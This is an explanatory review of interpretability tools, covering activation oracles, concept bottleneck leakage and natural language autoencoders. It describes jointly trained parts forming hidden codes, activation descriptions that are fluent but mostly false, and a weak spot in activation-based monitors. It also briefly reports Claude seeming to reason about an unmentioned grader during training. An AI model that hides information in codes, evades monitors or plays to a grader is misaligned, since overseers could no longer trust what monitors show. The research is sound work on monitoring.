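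Even so, some words come up more often than others. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checked how often the descriptions of each model mentioned words planted in the other models. For one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40 percent of the descriptions where a different word was correct, so correct mentions of "book" count for little. The same check would show how much of an oracle's score on favourite foods comes from naming popular foods.

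A trained verbalizer can also miss information that is present in the activations. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that stopped reporting a concept after being fine-tuned on it. An ordinary oracle could still name the concept from the same activations, and a linear probe could still detect it inside the fine-tuned oracle. Training a verbalizer on the planted facts may therefore damage its ability to report them, so a score of zero doesn't show that the target lacks those facts.

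### Text inversion

About 600,000 of the oracles' training examples involve predicting nearby words, so the oracles are probably good at reconstructing text and could answer questions from that text alone. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) calls this text inversion. If a model has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have recovered only the words.

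They tested this by keeping the words the same and changing what the model had read before them. In 25 pairs of problems, one version gave all the necessary information and the other left some out. From the model's solutions, they collected 54 neutral phrases that could appear with either version, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle received the activations of each phrase from both contexts. It gave the same classification for both in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

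In a second experiment, the oracle had to explain why a model backtracked, meaning that it stopped and reconsidered its reasoning. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason about 10 percent of the time. After Jakkli and colleagues removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5 percent remained. They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases to change why the model backtracked, without changing the words whose activations the oracle received. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before those words.

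The oracle's own knowledge was also a problem. Some Chinese models know facts about politically sensitive events but refuse to discuss them, and Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what such a model was hiding. An ordinary copy of the model did about as well from the transcript alone. The oracle revealed censored facts more readily when it received no activations, apparently because its training had weakened the censorship. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends a no-activation control as standard. If a verbalizer gets only the question, its score reflects its prior and its guesses. Adding the text shows what it can infer from the input.

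The oracles did pass one test that text inversion can't explain. Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate. The model's text hardly changed, and a language model reading it didn't detect the shift, but the oracle did.

Bauer and colleagues dispute some of the negative results. Qwen oracles often answer "No" whatever the question, so counting correct answers can hide a real signal. On detecting whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. But ranking responses by its relative preference for "Yes" put a flattering response above an honest one with probability 0.83. The bias toward "No" can't fully explain the disagreement, because Jakkli and colleagues had used the same ranking score and got 0.60, though from only 20 prompts. Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles explained backtracking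 better with the activations of 50 tokens than with one, and that with 50 they beat the text-only baseline.

However, that baseline had no special training. Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same questions, giving it the full preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this only once and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result holds up, oracles would still be useful for finding which activation contains a piece of information, but they wouldn't be better monitors than a model that reads the text.

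Zhao and colleagues make the inversion explicit instead of trying to prevent it. Their verbalizer first reconstructs the text without seeing the question, and a separate model then answers from the reconstruction alone. On Llama 3.1 8B this method scored 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. Researchers can check whether a mistake in the answer was already in the reconstruction. But the verbalizer can still invent plausible details, and it can score well by recovering the input, so a high score gives little evidence about what the target has learned beyond the text.

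### Swapping the activation

In an activation swap, the experimenter asks the verbalizer the same question but inserts an activation from another case, much like giving a decoder the scan from a different photograph. If the verbalizer still outputs "biryani" when given the activation from a case about someone who likes asado, the original activation probably didn't determine the answer.

Inserting any activation from another input can disrupt a model, so the swap also needs a control. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) swapped activations between questions a model had answered with high confidence and questions it had answered with low confidence. It also swapped them between questions with equal confidence, to measure the disruption alone. The equivalent control for PersonaQA is to swap activations between two people with the same favourite food, which should leave the answer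 unchanged.

But the names change along with the activations, so a verbalizer that guesses from names could pass. Jakkli and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same words in different contexts, and Bauer and colleagues include a similar test in their evaluation suite. Planted facts allow a stricter test, in which the same sentence is run through two targets that have learned different facts about the same person. The verbalizer's answer should then change with the target.

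Another option is to use the language model's prior to suggest answers but not to choose between them. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) have a model propose candidate concepts, compute a representation of each one, and rank the candidates by how well their representations match the original activation. When they made sure the right concept was among the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80 to 99 percent of prompts across five models. When they didn't, the figure was 23 to 62 percent, mostly because the model often failed to propose the right concept.

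### The same tests for pictures

For drawn heads, the input-only baseline is a new decoder that receives the photograph instead of the network's features. It trains on the same part pictures as the original decoder and has the same design, apart from a first layer that accepts pixels. If it draws equally good heads, the original drawings are no evidence that the network had found the head. If it does worse, the network probably helped, but perhaps only because its layers gave the decoder more processing to build on. An untrained network with its own decoder tests for that. If the pixel decoder does better, that doesn't show that the network learned nothing, and neither does losing to random weights.

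A planted concept has to be something the photograph doesn't show. The experimenter could take many photographs of 80 horses and assign each horse one of eight invented emblems, such as a spiral or a comb. Two networks with the same starting weights would train on the same photographs, with pictures of the emblems as concept-level supervision. For 40 of the horses, both networks would learn the same emblem, and for each of the other 40, the two networks would learn different emblems. Both would have had equal practice at drawing, unlike the networks in Wang and Zhu's contrast.

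The experimenter would then discard the decoders from this training, freeze both networks and train a new decoder on each, using only the 40 horses with shared emblems. When tested on the same photograph of one of the other horses, one network's decoder should draw a spiral and the other's a comb. A pixel decoder would have only a one-in-eight chance of drawing the right emblem. The new decoders were not trained on these horses' emblems, so they couldn't have memorized them. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a network might store the two groups' emblems in different ways.

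To reverse the mismatch, the experimenter would train another decoder to draw the first network's emblems for all 80 horses, but give it features from the second network. If it draws those emblems for new photographs of the same horses, the decoder itself has learned to recognise the horses and remember their emblems. Drawings from a decoder of that design would then be weak evidence of what a network has learned whenever the decoder could have learned the answers itself.

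## Checking for hidden codes when both parts are trained together

The emblem experiment discards the decoders that trained alongside the networks because two parts that train together can develop a private code. Suppose the forensic artist and one witness have worked together for a month, and their supervisor checks only whether the drawings look like the right man. The witness may start saying "thin" whenever a man has a scar on his left cheek, and the artist may learn to draw the scar. The drawings will be excellent, but anyone else who reads the witness's notes will wrongly take "thin" to describe the man's build.

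The same can happen when both parts of a system are trained on one shared score and one passes a label or text to the other. The score depends on the final result, so nothing forces the label or text to keep its ordinary meaning. Wang and Zhu's extractors and mapper are also trained jointly, but researchers have studied hidden codes most closely in concept bottleneck models and natural language autoencoders, where people are meant to read the middle layer.

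### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck model

In a concept bottleneck model for birds, a concept encoder $g$ turns the photograph $x$ into a score for each named concept, such as "grey wings", and a head $f$ predicts the species $y$ from those scores alone. A person can correct a wrong score, and the head then recomputes the species. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish three ways of training the two parts:

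- **Independent training** teaches the encoder to predict the true concept labels $c$ from photographs, and separately teaches the head to predict species from the true labels.
- **Sequential training** starts with the encoder, then freezes it and trains the head on the encoder's scores.
- **Joint training** adjusts both parts at once to minimise

$$\lambda\, L_c(g(x),c) + L_y(f(g(x)),y),$$

where $L_c$ penalises wrong concept scores, $L_y$ penalises wrong species, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

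Only joint training lets errors in predicting the species change the concept scores. In sequential training, the head can use any extra information the scores happen to contain, but the encoder isn't rewarded for adding more.

### A species code in the second decimal place

Suppose there are four equally common species, and a jointly trained encoder gives "grey wings" these scores:

| Species | True label | Score |
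|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.71 |
| B | 1 | 0.74 |
| C | 0 | 0.21 |
| D | 0 | 0.24 |

With a threshold of 0.5, every score is correct, so concept accuracy is 100 percent. The true label only narrows the species down to two, but a head that distinguishes 0.71 from 0.74 can identify the species. This extra information is called leakage.

The code barely raises the concept loss. With the usual logarithmic penalty, this loss averages 0.3218 for species A and B, compared with 0.3216 if both had a score of 0.725. Without the difference in scores, the head could at best give each species a probability of one half, for a penalty of 0.69. The code therefore adds 0.0002 to the concept loss and cuts the species loss by up to 0.69, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 3,000 for the code to increase the total loss.

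The code causes errors when someone corrects the concept scores. A person who looks at a grey-winged bird with a score of 0.71 might raise the score to 1. The head has learned to classify anything above 0.725 as species B, so it misclassifies every bird of species A after this correction. If the person also sets the scores of brown-winged birds to 0, the head classifies all of them as species C. Accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent, even though every concept score is now correct.

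Parisini and colleagues give a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the score for tumour grade also encodes signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade will also change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the information in a score with the information in the true label. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) for concept $i$ is

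$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i;y) - I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the score, $I$ is mutual information and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class. In the example, the score carries two bits about the species, the label carries one, and $H(y)$ is two bits, so CTL is 0.5. A second measure, interconcept leakage, does the same for the information that two concept scores carry about each other.

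They also took pairs of jointly trained models with almost identical accuracy on artificial datasets, replaced all the scores with true labels, and measured how far each model's head then fell short of one trained on true labels from the start.

| Dataset | Concept scores | $\lambda$ | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Shortfall with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities | 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
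| TabularToy | Unbounded | 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Unbounded | 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Unbounded | 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities | 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities | 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Both 3dshapes models predict concepts and classes with perfect accuracy, but the class accuracy of one falls by 67 points when it receives the concept labels that its scores are supposed to represent. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this drop ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

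A large shortfall is good evidence of a hidden code, but a code can exist without a shortfall. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with vectors instead of a single score, are given true labels during training, so they can do well in this test even when their vectors carry a lot of extra information about the class.

The largest gap comes from a dataset whose concepts can't determine the class. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested bottleneck models on PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 part labels. A head trained on the true part labels reached about 12 percent accuracy. Models with soft scores, which aren't rounded to 0 or 1, reached 71 to 75 percent, with concept accuracy of at least 98 percent. Most of their class accuracy must therefore have come from something other than which parts were present.

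The wing example shows that scores can carry a hidden code even when concept accuracy is perfect. Alshami and colleagues suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy limits leakage in these models, but the class accuracies make that hard to accept. CTL can understate leakage because it measures each concept separately and averages the results. If each of 40 scores leaked a different fortieth of the information about the class, the average CTL would be only 0.025, but the scores together would identify the class.

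Leakage can also be low because the model ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so its low value doesn't show that the concepts are trustworthy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a separate form of leakage.

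Shuffling the concept labels gives a more direct check. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each model after replacing every photograph's concept labels with those of another. The labels keep their usual frequencies and combinations but are unrelated to the image or the class. If the retrained model still classifies well, its head is getting class information from something other than the concepts' meaning. The paper's own model passed this test, but LF-CBM, an older model whose head takes continuous concept activations as input, leaked strongly.

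### Concept labels don't guarantee pure concepts

A concept score is pure if it reveals no more about the other concepts than the true label does. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, test this with fresh decoders. For every pair of concepts, they freeze the model and train a small new network to predict the true value of concept $j$ from the learned representation of concept $i$. They then do the same using the true value of concept $i$. With the two sets of results in $k$ by $k$ tables $\pi(\hat{c},c)$ and $\pi(c,c)$, the oracle impurity score is

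$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert \pi(\hat{c},c) - \pi(c,c)\rVert_F,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences. The comparison with true labels is necessary because real concepts go together. Knowing that a bird has webbed feet says something about its beak even if the score is perfectly pure.

To test the measure, they built a hidden code by hand. Each of five yes-or-no concepts had a score between 0.95 and 1 for "yes" and between 0 and 0.05 for "no". In the pure version, each score was drawn at random from its range. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 narrow slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts, so any single score was enough to work out all five concepts. The impurity score rose from 4.7 percent in the pure version to 22.6 percent in the impure one, while several established measures of how well a network separates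 its concepts barely changed.

Training with concept labels did not always produce pure concepts. Jointly trained bottleneck models learned the purest concepts of the methods compared, but concept whitening, which also trains with concept labels, learned concepts about as impure as those from methods trained without labels, or worse.

Another experiment shows how impurity can go unnoticed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave most training images a background colour that depended on the class, then tested the model on images without this clue. It still predicted the concepts about as well as a model trained on clean images, but it predicted the classes poorly, even though the concepts fully determine the class in this dataset. Its concept scores had apparently also encoded the background colour.

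Parisini and colleagues found that the impurity score was well above zero even for independently trained models with rounded concepts, which can't leak. They also found that it varied widely between repeated measurements, because each measurement trains new networks. Anyone who uses the score should therefore also measure a rounded model as a baseline, and repeat both measurements.

### Remedies and their costs

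Independent training with concepts rounded to 0 or 1 removes the code in the wing example, since 0.71 and 0.74 both become 1. Its cost depends on how well the concepts determine the class. Alshami and colleagues report these class accuracies:

| Dataset | Rounded concepts (%) | Soft scores (%) | Ordinary classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 72–73 | 70–74 | 73 |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70 | 80–83 | 89 |
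| PartImageNet | 9–10 | 71–75 | 77 |

For birds, rounding barely lowers accuracy. On PartImageNet it lowers accuracy by more than 60 points, to 9 to 10 percent, but that is close to what the true part labels allow, so adding concepts is the better remedy there. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc way to restrict the information, and warns that concept embedding models may be harder to interpret than ordinary ones because their richer representations leak more.

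Giving the concepts more weight, $\lambda$, in joint training is a milder remedy. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage falls as $\lambda$ rises but never reaches zero. Above a $\lambda$ of about 10, the models often learned the classes poorly or leakage rose again.

Sequential training helps too, but the head can still learn to rely on more than the concepts. One researcher trained bottleneck models on the CUB photographs using each photograph's own concept labels, which are rather noisy. The joint models reached about 70 percent accuracy and the sequential ones about 40. When true labels replaced the concept scores, accuracy fell to about 15 percent for the joint models and about 30 for the sequential ones.

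The same experiments revealed a weakness in another possible check, swapping heads between two models. Two joint models with different random starts for their concept layers could read each other's scores almost as well as their own. Both had started from the same pretrained network, which apparently led them to the same code, so a swap would not have exposed it. Models that weighted the concepts differently or started from random networks were much worse at reading each other's scores.

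### Descriptions in place of scores

In a natural language autoencoder, the middle layer is the verbalizer's description of an activation $h$, from which the reconstructor produces an estimate $\hat{h}$. The usual score for the estimate is the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always answering with the average, and 1 is perfect.

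In early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, some runs produced garbled text while their FVE kept rising, so the two models had found a code that people couldn't read. The researchers therefore added a warm start. Claude reads snippets of text and writes summaries of what a language model might be attending to at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from the summaries. The warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its warm-start style.

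The descriptions also became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested autoencoders for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers, and scores improved as training went on. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on a classification task. They point out that a language model with the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores don't show that the descriptions reveal anything beyond the text.

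### Paraphrasing the description

If the verbalizer hides information in its choice or order of words, rewriting the description should destroy that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased it or translated it into French, then gave the result to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow with training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but those changes also remove content.

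They also edited descriptions to test whether the words correspond to anything that affects the output of the model under study. Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. Claude then ended the second line with "mouse" or a word that rhymes with it about half the time, so the word in the description evidently corresponded to something that could affect the next line.

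Paraphrasing can't detect a code carried by the claims themselves. If the false statement "this text concerns a Portuguese fishing village" regularly stands for some property of the activation, a French translation will contain the same false statement, and the reconstructor can use it just as well.

### Starting from false statements

To test for such a code, researchers in 2026 trained two autoencoders on the language model Qwen2.5-7B from different starting points. One started with Claude's usual summaries, and the other with summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. After joint training, the researchers had Claude judge whether the statements in the descriptions of 1,000 new texts were plausible, meaning true of the text.

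| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the first, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore almost no evidence that a description is true. Joint training made the descriptions less accurate even from the usual starting point.

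The false descriptions may have contained some truth that the reconstructor could use. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else, and that word strongly affects an activation taken at its position. When the researchers kept only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last word, FVE still reached 0.67. The false statements may also have been related to the text in ways the reconstructor could learn, which would be a hidden code in the full sense. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

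Joint training did remove useless text. In another version, every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, and that sentence disappeared within the first 12 percent of joint training. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without giving any information about them.

These results come from a small model and a small training set. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 were more accurate. The text supported 64 percent of the claims about general themes, but only 24 percent of the claims about specific details.

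### More informative and less accurate

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether descriptions are useful and true. To measure usefulness, they had a language model answer questions using the description, without seeing the original text. Some questions required telling apart statements such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", so knowing the topic wasn't enough. To measure truth, they had another judge compare each claim in the description with the text.

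During training on three open models, the descriptions became more useful, but the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support also rose. For one text about a man named Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description gave three other names. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, 76 to 93 percent of claims lacked support, yet the descriptions were enough to pick the right continuation of a text from ten options at least 96 percent of the time.

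Part of the problem may lie in the reward. If activations are scaled to length 1 and $\mu(z)$ is the average of all activations that could have produced the description $z$, the lowest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert\mu(z)\rVert .$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, east, south or west. The description "north or south" rules out half the possibilities, but north and south average to zero, so the error stays at 2. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for a true and useful description.

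Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. The description "north or south" then helps because it rules out an eastward reading of the noisy copy.

| Model under study | Unsupported claims, standard (%) | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA (%) | Classification, standard (%) | Classification, Flow-NLA (%) |
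|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

Even with the new reward, most claims are unsupported. The judge could check claims only against the text, so these figures don't measure how many claims about the model's own processing are false.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can't test that second kind of claim. For example, a description might be "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough to find the right activation, in which case the score would be the same even if the second half were false or missing. Reconstruction tests whether a description is enough to identify an activation, but an explanation also has to say correctly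 what the activation does.

The edited rhyme looks like a counterexample, since changing the words changed what Claude wrote. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word only selected a different activation, and that the evidence about its role came from the experiment on Claude, not from the reconstruction score. Their reply seems right, and it limits the usual advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. That advice works for a rhyme, but people most want these tools for hidden beliefs and goals, which often can't be checked independently.

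### Naming a planted word

The best evidence that descriptions draw on the activations comes from *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), which reports a secret-word test like the one for activation oracles. The test used twelve fine-tuned copies of four language models, each copy with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as its secret word. The verbalizers had trained only on the original models, so they couldn't have learned which copy had which secret, but they named the right word at 14 to 27 percent of positions in the conversations.

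The prompts didn't contain any of the words, and part of each conversation was identical for all three copies of a model. In that shared part, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12 to 25 percent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 percent of the time. Neither the shared text nor the verbalizer's prior can explain the difference. But these copies had been trained specifically to keep one word active, and a description that names the word doesn't explain how the model uses it.

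### Improved training, and how far Anthropic relies on it

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward for statements a judge could verify. Applying the reward throughout training reduced false claims mainly by making the descriptions vague. Applying it only for the last 50 steps made the claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere, although the descriptions became worse at reporting concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations.

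They also measured how much of the reconstruction score could come from copying. One of their autoencoders, which read activations from 12 consecutive positions and often quoted the text word for word, reached an FVE of about 0.8. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached 0.64. A short quotation alone can therefore produce an FVE of 0.64, so that is a much more useful baseline than zero.

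In one comparison, Qwen3-8B guessed when a passage was written, or its author's age or native language, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text alone. This held for almost all of 32 phrasings of the questions. However, the verbalizer had learned from summaries by a stronger model, which may have taught it to comment on such things. With longer training, the descriptions became worse at revealing a passage's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction improved.

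Anthropic uses these tools despite their faults. Bazzani and Mossing report that, during Claude Opus 4.8's training, researchers used descriptions to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. According to Lindsey's update, by December 2026 Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the tools weren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

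### Fresh decoders for drawings

A fresh decoder can expose a hidden code only if it can't learn the code during training. A new decoder trained on a frozen network's features and the original targets can learn whatever code the old decoder used, just as a new artist who studies the witness's old notes beside the finished drawings will soon work out that "thin" means a scar. The new decoder's success shows that the features contain the information, but not that they represent the concepts they are labeled with.

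Experimenters can check for a hidden code by replacing the part that was trained with the network. For a bottleneck model, they can train a new head on true labels and then give it the network's scores. For descriptions, they can have a separate language model answer questions from the text, as in Lek and colleagues' test. Neither replacement was trained with the network, so it can use only the public meaning of the scores or text. If it does much worse than the original part, the original was probably relying on something other than that meaning.

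The features from TCNL's head extractor have no public meaning apart from the name "head", so it is better to test whether they are pure. The experimenter would freeze the network and train a new decoder to draw the legs from the head features. The legs can be partly predicted from a horse's head, so the experimenter would train another new decoder to draw them from the annotated head pictures, as a baseline. Suppose this baseline has an MSE of 300. If the decoder using the head features has an MSE of about 290, those features contain little about the legs beyond what can be predicted from the head. If its MSE is 90, they contain much more. An extractor that copied the photograph would fail this test, because the copy would include the legs.

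The test also helps with the practice problem in Wang and Zhu's contrast. If the drawing losses only taught the extractors to keep more detail, the supervised head features should give better drawings of both heads and legs than the unsupervised ones. If supervision taught the head extractor to select the head, its features should give better drawings of heads but not of legs.

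## Testing the concept without a decoder

If concept supervision taught a network what a leg is, we should be able to tell from its behaviour, without a decoder to draw the leg. The network's prediction about the leg should depend on the leg in the photograph and still be right when the animal has an unusual combination of parts. If the leg matters to the class, changing the network's information about the leg should also change the classification.

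Researchers have mostly run such tests on concept bottleneck models. Unlike a drawing, a concept score can't contain invented detail, but the network can still predict the score from other information, such as the species.

### Covering the concept

Wang and Zhu erased heads from photographs to count what they call "concept-related neurons", but they don't describe erasing another part for comparison. Any blank patch can disturb a network, so a region test needs two versions of each photograph, one with the concept covered and one with something else covered.

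Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran this test in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), using the CUB bird photographs, everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, and artificial images of squares and triangles. They blacked out either the region that shows a concept or the region of an unrelated concept, and measured the average change in the predicted probability.

| Images | Model | Concept covered | Unrelated region covered |
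|---|---|---|---|
| Squares and triangles | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Squares and triangles | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |

Covering a bird's tail affected predictions about the tail hardly more than covering another part did. But the ordinary model clearly passed the test on the artificial images, where each shape is chosen independently of the others. The concept embedding model failed even on those images, so independent concepts aren't enough for every design to pass.

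The ordinary model's success had limits too. Raman and colleagues could completely reverse its predictions by computing misleading pixel changes outside the concept's region. Neural networks are often vulnerable to such changes, so this result is weaker evidence about concepts than the results with black patches.

### Labels that describe the species

Part of the failure comes from the bird labels. Most studies use a version of CUB from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). That paper reduced 312 attributes to 112 and took a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. For example, a blue jay facing the camera has the same tail labels as one seen from behind.

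Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82 percent of the time. A network can get every label right by recognising the species and looking up its attributes. Training also doesn't teach it to lower its tail score when the tail is hidden, because the label stays the same. We should therefore expect a network trained on these labels to fail the region test, even though the labels count as concept-level supervision.

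Saralajew and colleagues tested this with a network that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could trace every score to an exact place. They counted a score as correctly placed if its patch lay close to the annotated body part. With species-level labels, this was true of 80 percent of head concepts but only 18 percent of body concepts, because the network was using the head to predict the colour of the body. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59 percent for head concepts and 46 percent for body concepts, but still only 8 percent for tail concepts and 4 percent for leg concepts.

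They also blurred body parts in networks trained with species-level labels. In the patch-based network, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the body part a concept refers to lowered that concept's score by 0.437 on average. Blurring a random patch lowered it by about 0.08, and blurring an unrelated body part lowered it by about 0.28. Most of the effect came from heads. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring any other part lowered the scores of its concepts by only 0.135.

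A concept embedding model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 when the relevant part was blurred and by about 0.031 when an unrelated part was blurred.

### Supervised concepts that passed

Concept supervision can produce the right response if it specifies where the concept is and what should happen when it disappears. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a bottleneck model in which each concept has a map of scores across the image, and the concept's overall score is the map's average. They added two kinds of training to the usual training on concept and class labels. One used annotated regions to raise the map's values inside the concept's region and lower them outside. The other disturbed regions of the training images and rewarded the network if the concept's score fell when its own region was disturbed and stayed the same when a different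 region was disturbed.

To test the result, they filled the concept's region with the average colour of the rest of the image. As a control, they did the same to similarly sized areas elsewhere on the object. The table gives the percentage of cases in which covering the concept lowered its score more than covering the control areas did. A network that responded equally to both would get about 50%.

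| Images | Concept embedding model | Yan's model, labels only | With regions | With regions and disturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (everyday objects) | 51.3 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 78.2 |
| Pascal-Part (parts of objects and animals) | 62.0 | 78.2 | 79.7 | 94.2 |
| MonuMAI (building facades) | 69.3 | 82.3 | 83.6 | 95.5 |
| FunnyBirds (computer-generated birds) | 82.8 | 92.9 | 93.9 | 96.4 |
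| CUB | 67.7 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 96.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 53.8 | 76.1 | 90.8 | 100.0 |

Ordinary concept labels were often enough to produce a score well above 50. The score was 66.3 on CUB, where Yan and colleagues used labels for individual photographs.

Adding regions made little difference on most datasets. On CUB, it raised the share of maps that peaked near the right body part from 17.8 to 98.2 percent, but the covering test result hardly changed. Yan and colleagues point out that features at one location can encode information from elsewhere in the image. A map can therefore peak on the wing while its value there depends on the whole bird, so the maps alone can't show that the problem is solved.

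The networks in the last column were trained on something close to the test. The test used a flat colour where training had used blur and noise, so the networks hadn't simply learned to recognise one kind of patch. They may still have partly learned to detect that something is covering the place where a wing should be. Also, only one network was trained for each setting. Even so, these are the clearest cases of supervised concepts depending on the right evidence, and the extra training hardly affected classification. On CUB, accuracy was 86.2 percent with labels only and 85.9 percent with all the extra training.

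### When two concepts always appear together

A network can also predict one concept from another. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, studied this with computer-generated scenes containing two to four objects from a set of six shapes. In one training set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) always appeared together. When they tested the network on scenes in which the two were independent, its predictions were correct 99.5 percent of the time for the torus and 43.1 percent for the icosphere.

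That second figure is close to what the network would score by reporting an icosphere whenever it detected a torus. If scenes contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, this rule is right 44 percent of the time. The labels did not favor any other rule, because "torus" and "icosphere" had identical labels in training. Accuracy also fell for other pairs. When cubes and spheres always appeared together, it was 66 percent for cubes and 78 percent for spheres.

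The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If each shape appears in half the scenes and the correlation is $r$, then a share of

$$\frac{1-r}{2}$$

of the scenes contains only one of the two. At a correlation of 0.94, this is 3 percent, or 300 scenes in 10,000, and the network has to learn the difference from those. Heidemann and colleagues made these scenes count 14 times as much in training, which raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9 to 80.6 percent. At a correlation of 0.88, there are twice as many such scenes, and a weight of 12 raised accuracy from 93.4 to 97.0 percent.

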